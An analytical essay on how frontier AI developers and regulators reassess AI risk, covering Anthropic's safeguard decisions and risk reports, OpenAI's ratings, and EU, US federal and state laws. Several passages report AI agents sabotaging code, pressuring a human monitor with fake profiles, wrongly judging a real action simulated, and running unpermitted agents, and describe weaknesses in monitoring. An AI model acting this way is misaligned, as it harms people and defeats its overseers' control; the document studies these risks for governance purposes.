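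These safeguards were in place at launch, and outside testers had already attacked the classifiers when they were used with the previous model. Those attacks and other tests revealed a few potentially effective ways to bypass the classifiers, and Anthropic says it found fixes for them. However, the classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, one of the four kinds the threshold covered.

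Preparation also took longer than the three months assumed in the earlier interval formula. Anthropic published a non-binding plan for its ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, when it was already developing some of them, and activated the safeguards seven months later. With a lead time of seven months and a score rising by 2 points a month, the longest safe interval between assessments falls from six months to two. Anthropic might have worked faster in an emergency, but a developer that began only after a bad test result could easily have a model ready long before its safeguards.

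The company said it would continue testing Opus 4 and might return to ASL-2 if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. It set no deadline for deciding, so the precaution could last indefinitely without anyone determining whether it was necessary.

### OpenAI's first "High" rating in biology

Two months after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse, use software and carry out tasks for a user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classified as having "High" capability for biological risk. OpenAI applied that level to models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

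OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent met this definition. It applied the higher level as a precaution and activated the associated safeguards for the launch, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. An outside analysis, *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, says that OpenAI's framework required both safeguards against misuse and security controls at this level. The company also strengthened the controls it had used for an earlier browsing agent, because the new agent had access to a computer terminal and would reach more people.

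The same analysis found that the agent performed about as well as earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities, so the scores alone don't explain why the risk level rose with this product. The agent's tools and wider audience may have mattered, or OpenAI may have become less confident that a system with such scores was safe. The level might not have risen under a rule that depended only on higher scores.

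After the change, OpenAI for the first time justified releasing the product by pointing to its safeguards rather than to the model's lack of dangerous abilities. That makes a failed filter much more serious. A developer in this position has to retest its safeguards at least as carefully as it retests the model.

In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision and argued that such precaution is essential with new technology. OpenAI then treated gpt-5-thinking the same way, also without definitive evidence, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5*. By then, precaution had become the normal response to an uncertain result. I think most assessors would agree that it is the right response when the safeguards are ready and the possible harm is a mass-casualty weapon.

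### Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026

In 2026 Anthropic faced a similar question about AI research. Its policy at the time had a threshold, AI R&D-4, for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research work. Such a model could sabotage its successors. Once a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case that identified the most pressing risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explained how the company had reduced them.

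Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It did so for Opus 4.6 and published the external version of the report on 10 February 2026. It had already issued the model's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, so the public report apparently came after the model.

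This approach avoids a dispute over whether a model has crossed the threshold, but a report lowers risk only if writing it leads someone to fix something. In the 2025 cases, the higher level brought in filters and security controls that outsiders could try to break, while in this case the added measure was mainly an explanation of the risk and the protections against it.

### The training delay of November 2026

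Anthropic's most drastic precaution was to delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Neither a risk level nor an incident prompted the delay, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making models more capable.

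In the 2025 cases, evidence about a particular model led to a higher risk level, which triggered safeguards the developer had already planned. In November 2026, Anthropic's leaders judged that they needed more time before the next model existed. The company had clarified in April that it remained free to pause development even when its policy did not require a pause, though the policy would also have allowed it to continue.

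The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the effect of the six-week training delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026). It estimated that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the delay's length. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay and other companies had not stopped theirs.

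That estimate doesn't settle whether the delay was worthwhile, because when dangerous capabilities arrive isn't the only thing that matters. If Anthropic needs six more weeks to make its next model's weights hard to steal, a six-week delay gives it all the time it needs. The delay's value depends on what the company improves by January, and outsiders can judge that only if it publishes the results.

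### The cost of false alarms

Raising a risk level too readily can bring in safeguards that block many harmless requests for each dangerous one they stop. Suppose users send a model 10 million requests a day, of which ten are dangerous. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly blocks one in every 10,000 harmless requests will block about 1,000 harmless requests a day, or roughly 110 for each dangerous one it stops.

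A filter for biological weapons is most likely to make errors on requests from biologists. If it wrongly blocks about 1,000 of 10 million requests, and nearly all of those are among 100,000 requests about biology, it will block about one in every hundred biology requests. Some of those may come from people developing vaccines. The filter also uses computing power on every request, although Anthropic expected its own filter to add only a moderate amount of computation.

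Anthropic reduced the first problem by keeping its filters narrow and exempting some verified organisations from them. To qualify, an organisation had to have an existing relationship with the company, show that it was legitimate, meet basic security standards and have a history of following the rules. Anthropic continued to monitor exempt users and could restore the filters. Exemptions seem better than weakening the filters for everyone, but they favour established laboratories over new companies and independent scientists. An attacker who takes over an exempt account also gets past the strongest safeguard.

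A precaution that later proves unnecessary still has some value. Anthropic wanted to practise with its ASL-3 protections before it needed them, and running them on a real product would have revealed faults that no rehearsal would. This argument is weaker for the benefits department. If it moves to Level III by mistake, it spends 10,000 hours a year on decisions that the software could have made, and claimants may wait longer for their money. For decision systems in particular, an organisation should count how often its new safeguards change an outcome. If case officers approve 10,000 recommendations and overturn none, either the software is excellent or the officers have stopped checking. The organisation can find out which by inserting some deliberately wrong recommendations.

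### Automatic rules and judgement

Canada's directive is close to an automatic rule because the risk level determines the minimum safeguards, so nobody has to argue for them each time. The decisions at frontier AI developers depended much more on judgement. Automatic rules hold up better under commercial or political pressure, but they can require the wrong safeguard.

The benefits software reached Level III because it took data from several sources and connected to another computer system. The most likely new error from these changes is that the software merges two people's records. A case officer who sees only the merged record will probably approve the wrong decision, so Level III's main safeguard, the officer's approval, would not catch the error. Checking that names and birth dates match across the sources would catch it. The directive's general duty to validate data might lead to such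 a check, but the move to Level III does not add one.

An automatic rule can also require something nobody knows how to do. The first version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer" between a model and the danger, but in October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques. It had also finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline because staff wanted to draw out the model's abilities more fully. The delay did little harm and improved the tests. Anthropic decided it needed more flexibility and extended the interval to six months.

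Flexibility can also serve a developer's convenience. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed what the ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. The policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, as well as any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and a skilled employee with legitimate access is very hard to stop. But because the change came so late, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic adjusted the standard to fit its safeguards. A critical post from the day of the launch, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, stressed that such policies were voluntary in the United States. In its 2026 rewrite of the policy, Anthropic gave up fixed threshold commitments, which leaves even more to judgement.

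Some of the most cautious decisions nonetheless came from judgement. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" although no score required it to, and Anthropic delayed its training run without a rule that required the delay. But the same people could have decided the opposite, and a competitor's launch or a bad financial quarter would have given them a reason to.

A sensible approach is to make the minimum safeguards automatic and let people add others at their discretion. Each risk level would require named safeguards by a fixed date, and the system would be restricted automatically if they weren't ready. Replacing a safeguard with a more suitable one, such as the matching check for the benefits software, would require written approval, with an expiry date, from someone outside the project. The requirements would also stay fixed during an assessment. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had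 to judge Opus 4's security by the standard in force before 14 May, or publish an exception and defend it.

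## Periodic risk reports by frontier AI developers

Since February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has relied mainly on reports, published every few months, in which the company explains how much risk it thinks its models pose and why it is continuing to develop them. The company no longer promises a particular set of safeguards at each future threshold. It raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in its February 2026 report to "low" in its August 2026 report. A model is misaligned, roughly, if it acts on aims or reasoning that its developer would reject. A setting is high-stakes if the model has access to important systems, such as those that train its successors.

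### The rules for risk reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose newest version (3.4) took effect on 8 July 2026, requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models and practices as of a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. It must cover every publicly released model, and any internal model that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. It must also cover any model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

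If Anthropic waits the full six months and uses the full 30 days, then by the time its next report appears, the previous one will describe the company as it was seven months earlier. Extra analyses partly address this delay. Anthropic must publish one when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Because the 30 days start at that determination, staff may have been using the model for some time before the public learns of the risks.

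Each report covers the ways a catastrophe could happen, the evidence about the models, the safeguards, and the risk that remains. Anthropic must explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also review the period since the last report, including changes to safeguards, missed safety goals, and decisions to start using riskier models internally. If Anthropic stops using a safeguard described in a report, it must disclose this, but usually not until the next report.

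Anthropic's own specialists draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive, who is also responsible for the company's commercial success, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then approve it and decide whether development continues. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors, afterwards. Their decision is final unless it depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to dangers other companies create anyway. In that case, the board and the trust must also approve it.

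Employees provide some check on this, because at least 200 of them receive the report without redactions and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Outside review is required only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research, though the trust can ask for a review at any time.

### What Anthropic gave up

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research centre, notes that this commitment remained in place until version 2.2. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the whole policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures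 to keep the risk acceptable.

The current policy lists separately what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two lists differ greatly for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise governments on detecting such threats. It recommends that the industry make even well-funded attackers unlikely to get past a model's safeguards or steal its weights. This would probably require security close to the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

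Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections. It also publishes a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals for security, alignment and other safeguards, and grades its own progress. The goals are not binding, though the company says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it has failed to meet it.

### The argument about one developer's restraint

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

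Suppose three developers pose independent annual risks of catastrophe, 1% for the most careful and 3% for each of the other two. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.97, or 6.9%. If the careful developer stops, the chance falls to 5.9%. But the others might then take more risks because they no longer have a competitor setting a good example. If their risks rise to 3.5% each, the total returns to 6.9%. They might instead slow down, since they would have less reason to hurry. Whether a pause helps therefore depends on how competitors react, which is hard to predict.

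Each developer can use the same reasoning to justify continuing, even though a joint pause would remove nearly all of the risk. Anthropic tries to address this with commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has, or will very soon have, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their protections. Neither commitment covers a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, the case that prompted the rewrite.

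The old thresholds had also proved hard to apply. Anthropic says its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't easily argue that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. It supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A single company might also be unable to provide the safeguards for later levels. RAND described its highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

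These are good reasons not to promise the highest level of security, but weaker reasons to drop all fixed commitments. A company can still promise things within its control, such as never running unmonitored agents on its most sensitive computers.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's rewrite of the policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The value of those promises is debatable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored company policies in December 2025, before the rewrite, and Anthropic came first with only 34%. The median was 18%, and commitments were often too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. Anthropic has loosened what was, by that measure, the industry's strongest policy, though it was far from strict.

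Anthropic has continued to revise its thresholds since the rewrite. It changed the novel biological weapons threshold in May, and the automated research threshold in April and again on 8 July, a week before the coverage date of its August report. A model crosses the automated research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Under the July wording, a steady or slowing rate of progress doesn't count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic says it wants to detect progress that feeds on itself. The aim is coherent, but the revision rules out one way of crossing a threshold that can trigger compulsory outside review.

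Mowshowitz, reviewing the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, predicts that companies will change a threshold if a seemingly harmless model crosses it. He also expects them to act cautiously with an obviously dangerous model that technically stays below one. He argues that they should honour thresholds even when crossing one doesn't seem to matter, because people rushing to release a model will find reasons to make an exception.

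### The February and August ratings

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. The August ratings in the table come from Mowshowitz's account.

| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings, called "sabotage" in February | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
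| Chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible for known kinds; low but very uncertain for novel kinds | Low but not negligible |

The February rating for misalignment was almost the same as the earlier conclusion of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which covered the models in use in summer 2025.

Anthropic gave four main reasons for thinking that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage its work. Anthropic's experience with earlier models and the way it had trained this one gave little reason to expect dangerous goals. Tests before release had found none. The model also seemed unable to deceive those tests systematically, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. Finally, it was poor at complicated reasoning that it didn't write down, so a monitor reading its written reasoning had a good chance of noticing a plan for sabotage.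 Monitoring and security controls provided further protection.

Anthropic considered catastrophic sabotage very unlikely if models couldn't reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people closely reviewed everything they did, but considered sabotage highly plausible if models routinely did important technical work with very little supervision, as a senior employee does. The company moved quite far towards the more dangerous case between the two reports, as Claude came to lead much more of its AI research.

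### Why "very low" became "low"

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an extra analysis published with the powerful Claude Mythos Preview, had already rated the risk as very low but higher than for previous models. The next month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 and concluded in its *System Card* (2026) that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable one, so the rule on more capable models did not require another extra analysis.

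Anthropic published its August report on the 14th, with a coverage date of 15 July, 30 days earlier. The report included an internal model called Model 2, which Anthropic described as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", its strongest released model at the time. On an internal test of diagnosing research problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos Preview scored 54.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%.

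The report has a more formal argument about misalignment than its predecessor. In simplified notation, Anthropic breaks the risk down as:

*R* = Σ *p* × *h* × *u*

Here *p* is the probability that a kind of misalignment exists, *h* is the harm expected if it does, and *u* is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The sum covers misalignment the company knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour widely, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances. Anthropic considers the widespread kind very unlikely, because tests or ordinary use would probably have revealed it. It is less confident about the last kind, because tests might not reproduce the circumstances that trigger it.

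The formula is correct by definition, as Mowshowitz points out, but nobody knows how to measure its terms. The conclusion therefore depends on judgements such as "very unlikely" and "likely to be mitigated". Anthropic thought these judgements probably still supported a rating of "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

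Several such incidents had come to light in the weeks before publication. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its own evaluations. The earliest incident dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months, according to a letter to the company from the office of US Representative Casar. In one case, Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation. An earlier letter from the same office describes a test run by the UK's AI Security Institute, which disclosed it on 4 August. An agent using Mythos 5 reportedly tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person monitoring it.

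All of these discoveries came after the coverage date. The policy allows Anthropic to include later information but doesn't require it to include everything. If Anthropic had considered only what it knew on 15 July, the rating might have stayed at "very low" until the next report, which could be as late as February 2027.

The rating rose partly because Anthropic learned about behaviour that had been going on since April. The transcripts existed, but no one had examined them closely enough. The incidents weaken one argument behind both ratings, that Anthropic would notice if its models misbehaved. They don't prove the February rating was wrong, since they happened later and some involved a newer model.

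The risk itself had probably increased too. The models were more capable and did more of Anthropic's research, and one safeguard, monitoring their reasoning, had become less reliable. During training, the system that calculates rewards had accidentally been able to read some of the models' private reasoning, which can teach a model to make its reasoning look harmless. Anthropic estimated that this affected 0.2% of training episodes for Opus 4.6 but 5.1% for Mythos Preview, and believes that it made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially harder to monitor.

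The two ratings also don't measure quite the same thing. Anthropic's February definition of sabotage included harm that a model caused inadvertently, and mentioned innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. The August definition excludes honest mistakes. A model that accidentally spoiled the results of safety research would have counted in February but apparently not in August. On its own, the narrower definition should have lowered the rating, so the move from "very low" to "low" may understate the increase in risk. Mowshowitz, who also finds no strict definition of either term, would be inclined to call the risk "medium".

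The reason for the change in the weapons rating is clearer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months for traffic from about 50,000 people giving feedback on the models. A label marking the traffic as internal use had switched them off. Anthropic introduced the filters in May 2025 and disclosed the gap in August 2026, so the gap must have included February 2026. The February report therefore relied on a safeguard that was missing for this traffic. In August, Anthropic changed its February rating for this kind of risk to "low" as well. Stating this correction openly makes the two reports easier to compare.

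### What happened to the safeguards

The change in the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" did not automatically trigger any safeguard. Anthropic's policy ties its plans to capability thresholds and sets no fixed consequence for such a change. Under Canada's directive, by contrast, moving to a higher level triggers that level's minimum safeguards.

Anthropic had nonetheless strengthened some safeguards since February. It now uses Opus 4.8, which did not exist then, to review proposed code changes and to monitor a quarter of the potentially important actions that models take in its most common coding tools. Before using Model 2 widely, it held a review and tried the model in parts of the company with better controls. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, although Axios reports that the company isn't slowing development broadly. The risk report describes safeguards in place by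 15 July, so most of these measures came before the decision to raise the rating and can't have been a response to it.

Anthropic's monitoring still has large gaps. Its second stage removes false alarms so that staff need to read only about 50 transcripts a week. It cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the cases Anthropic measured, it also discarded most of the real problems. Some kinds of use are not monitored at all, and there are simple ways to switch monitoring off. In one incident, an employee whose AI use was not monitored asked an agent to start other agents on computers with very sensitive resources. Those agents ran without permission checks. Anthropic discovered the problem when an agent deleted other jobs, apparently by accident.

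Anthropic says it is working to extend monitoring to the employees and sensitive computers not yet covered. It also plans to keep complete logs of all critical AI development and have AI systems search them for signs of danger. By April it had launched the ambitious security research projects promised in its roadmap, but in August its protection of model weights was still at ASL-3, which does not aim to stop attacks by states. Model 2 is far more capable than Opus 4, the first model protected at that level, so keeping the same level means accepting more risk from theft.

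Mowshowitz was sceptical of the risk reports at first but came to value them because Anthropic disclosed embarrassing failures that it could have kept quiet. For instance, it admitted that filters meant to keep transcripts of deceptive AI behaviour out of its training data had not worked for several generations of models. Such disclosures are a benefit of the requirement to review past practice. But they protect people only if Anthropic fixes the faults or someone outside the company can make it do so, and the policy leaves the decision whether to fix them mostly to the executives who approve the report.

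### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. Their assessments of individual models usually accompany releases. For example, OpenAI announced its "High" ratings for biology when it launched ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and Google DeepMind published a system card for Gemini 3.1. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* criticises that card for lacking any substantive analysis of the risk of losing control of the model, although Google DeepMind acknowledged some related concerns.

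An assessment tied to a release is up to date when customers start using the model, while a six-monthly report may not be. But release assessments can miss risks inside the company. A developer that assessed only the models it released would never have to mention an unreleased model like Model 2, even if its researchers used it every day. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also taking part in an internal OpenAI test. The EU Code's six-monthly updates don't fill this gap, since they cover models on the market and go to the AI Office.

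Readers also can't compare the companies' ratings directly. The same model could merit both a "High" from OpenAI and a "low" from Anthropic, because OpenAI's rating describes what the model could help someone do before safeguards, and Anthropic's describes the risk left after them.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an outside assessment of several developers, examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without the company's permission. It covered internal use between 16 February and 16 March instead of a product launch. METR described the exercise as a pilot. Repeating it with the same definitions would show whether the risk at each company was rising or falling, which the companies' own ratings can't yet show reliably.

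## What laws require and whether organisations comply

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because the promise was voluntary. A legal duty is harder to avoid, but legislatures can change it. In 2026 the European Union postponed its main requirements for reassessing AI systems, and Colorado replaced its own requirements before they were due to take effect.

### The duties compared

| Law | Who has the duty | How often | On what event | What must follow | Status in December 2026 |
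|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: risk management and post-market monitoring | Providers of high-risk systems | Continuously, with regular reviews | Monitoring reveals a problem | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act: conformity assessment | Providers of high-risk systems | Before sale or use | Substantial modification | A new conformity assessment | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
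| EU AI Act: fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | Before first use | Part of the assessment goes out of date | An updated assessment | Starts in December 2027 |
| US federal memorandum on AI | Federal agencies with high-impact AI, except intelligence agencies | On a schedule the agency sets | Significant modification | Meet the minimum practices or stop using the AI | In force |
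| California SB 53 | Large frontier AI developers | Framework review yearly; internal-use risk summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule | New or substantially modified model | A published report; the developer must follow its own framework | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier AI developers | Framework review yearly | Critical safety incident | A report to the state within 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
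| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier AI developers | Independent audit yearly from 2028 | Broadly as in California and New York | Broadly as in California and New York | Starts at the beginning of 2027 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers using automated hiring tools | Bias audit yearly | None | A published summary | In force |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Organisations using high-risk systems | Yearly | Intentional and substantial modification | A new assessment within 90 days | Replaced in May 2026 |

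In the EU's AI Act, a provider is roughly the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer is the organisation that uses it. High-risk systems include those for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and those in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the start of most duties at 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses, 16 months later than planned, and at 2 August 2028 for the products. The technical standards for companies to follow were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise them. Legislators did not formally postpone the rules on post-market monitoring and conformity assessment, but these rules apply only to high-risk systems, and the section that defines such systems starts on the later dates.

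A conformity assessment checks that a system meets the act's technical requirements. A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's purpose. Providers can therefore describe future changes in advance and make them without a new assessment. This is practical for a system that keeps learning from new data, but it relies heavily on the provider's forecast of how the system will change.

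The act also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the start date, unless their design later changes significantly. One early sale is enough to exempt later copies of the same model. A company that sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 could still be selling the tool to private employers in 2032 without ever having done the act's risk management, as long as it hasn't significantly changed the design. But a system's risk can change even when its design doesn't, as happened with the hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed. The exemption also gives companies a reason to put off redesigns, including ones that would make a system safer. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. The GDPR's duty to review a data protection assessment applies throughout.

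US federal agencies already have binding rules on AI, set by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies operate. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces these rules through two memoranda. The Biden administration issued the first, which Friedler contributed to, in March 2024. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 and gave bias and equity a lower priority, but kept most of the structure, including the rule that an agency must meet the minimum practices or stop using the AI.

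Under the current memorandum, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency must complete an impact assessment before it deploys such a system. The assessment must include a schedule for reassessments and a procedure for repeating tests after a significant modification. Significant modifications include changes to a system's software, context or purpose that make earlier evaluations misleading. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a requirement, but must confirm each year that the waiver is still justified.

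The three state laws on frontier AI deal with catastrophic risk. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and that California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) calls Illinois's law the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers.

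California requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can enforce a developer's commitments, but the developer chooses them and can remove one it expects to miss, as long as it explains why.

None of these laws has a series of risk levels like Canada's, where each higher level can add safeguards. The EU and US agencies use a single threshold, so a reassessment there makes the most difference when it moves a system across that threshold. Organisations have an obvious reason to prefer that their systems fall below it.

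### Colorado's change of course

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, contained an unusually clear duty to reassess AI systems. An organisation that used a high-risk system to help decide who got a job, a loan or a home would have had to assess it every year, and again within 90 days of an intentional and substantial modification. The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement while a lawsuit was pending (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on 14 May.

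Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* does not require anyone to assess or reassess an AI system. Developers must instead tell their customers about "material updates", meaning updates likely to affect a system's relevant outputs, performance or intended use. Developers and customers must keep records for at least three years, and the developer's records must include version identifiers and lists of changes. A person who is refused something must receive an explanation within 30 days and can ask for a human to reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable".

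The new law still covers the changes that would have triggered a reassessment, but it drops the requirement to reassess. A landlord whose tenant-screening software changes will hear about the update, but the law does not require the landlord to test whether the new version turns away more disabled applicants.

The replacement law, which also repeals the old one, takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months after the old law's start date. Read literally, the old duties could have applied in between, but the court had already blocked enforcement when the governor signed the bill.

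Supporters of the change could argue that the 2024 law required too much of companies for an uncertain benefit. When Polis signed it, he expressed concern about its effect on the technology industry. The law firm Constangy, in *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, describes the new approach, which emphasises notice, records and human review, as more targeted. The bill also had support from outside industry. The Colorado General Assembly's summary of a hearing on the bill lists the ACLU of Colorado, a civil liberties group, and the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition among those who testified in favour. Such groups might accept the trade because an explanation and a human review of the decision could help someone who has just been refused a flat more than an assessment in a company's files would.

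The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US privacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the replacement law removes important safety and testing requirements. It lists impact assessments, risk management programmes, reports to the attorney general, and the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Companies remain liable under the state's existing discrimination laws.

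I think EPIC has the stronger argument when the harm is a pattern across many decisions. Suppose screening software rejects 30% of disabled applicants and 20% of otherwise similar applicants. Each rejected person sees only their own refusal, which may look reasonable, and a human who reconsiders that case will probably find nothing wrong. Only someone who compares many decisions can find the difference. The new rights are likely to work better than an annual assessment for correcting a mistake in one person's file, such as somebody else's eviction record. Colorado could have required both. Because the old duty never took effect as planned, nobody knows whether companies would have assessed their systems honestly.

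### High-impact AI in US agencies

Federal agencies publish an annual inventory of their AI uses, which makes them easier to study than private companies. *AI in Action*, a government summary of the 2024 inventory, reported that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the uses that could affect people's rights or safety, and independent evaluations for more than 70%. These figures are based on the agencies' own reports.

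*Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank Brookings, reports that agencies listed 445 high-impact uses of AI in 2025. More than 85% of those already deployed lacked some of the required information about how the agency was reducing the risk. An agency may still have completed its assessment and left part of the public record blank.

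Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, examined how the records changed from year to year. Matching entries across years was laborious because many uses have no lasting identifier and agencies rename them. They first linked entries with identical identifiers or titles, then scored the remaining pairs for similarity and reviewed the most likely matches by hand. This gave them 1,332 uses that appeared in both 2024 and 2025.

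In 2024, 272 of these AI uses counted as affecting rights or safety. A year later, 228 were high-impact and 44 were not, so roughly one in six had left the category that requires an impact assessment. Brookings matched uses by agency and name, and found 32 downgrades and a similar share that stayed high-impact. The basic definition hardly changed: in both years it covered AI whose output was a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. Some downgrades may still be right, because an agency can correct an earlier mistake or change how it uses a system.

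However, the explanations don't inspire much confidence. An agency must justify labelling a use "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", but can move one straight to "not high-impact" without giving a reason. Of the 28 uses moved straight to "not high-impact", 18 had no explanation. Agencies justified 109 uses that carried the first label, but with only 69 different texts. The Department of Justice pasted the same sentence, which restates the official definition, into all 32 of its entries, including the one for LexisNexis Accurint. It described Accurint's outputs identically in 2024 and 2025. It had left the impact assessment question blank in 2024, and in 2025 the question no longer applied.

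Similar uses also received different ratings. PATTERN, which scores the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, appeared twice in the 2025 inventory. The Office of Justice Programs rated it high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

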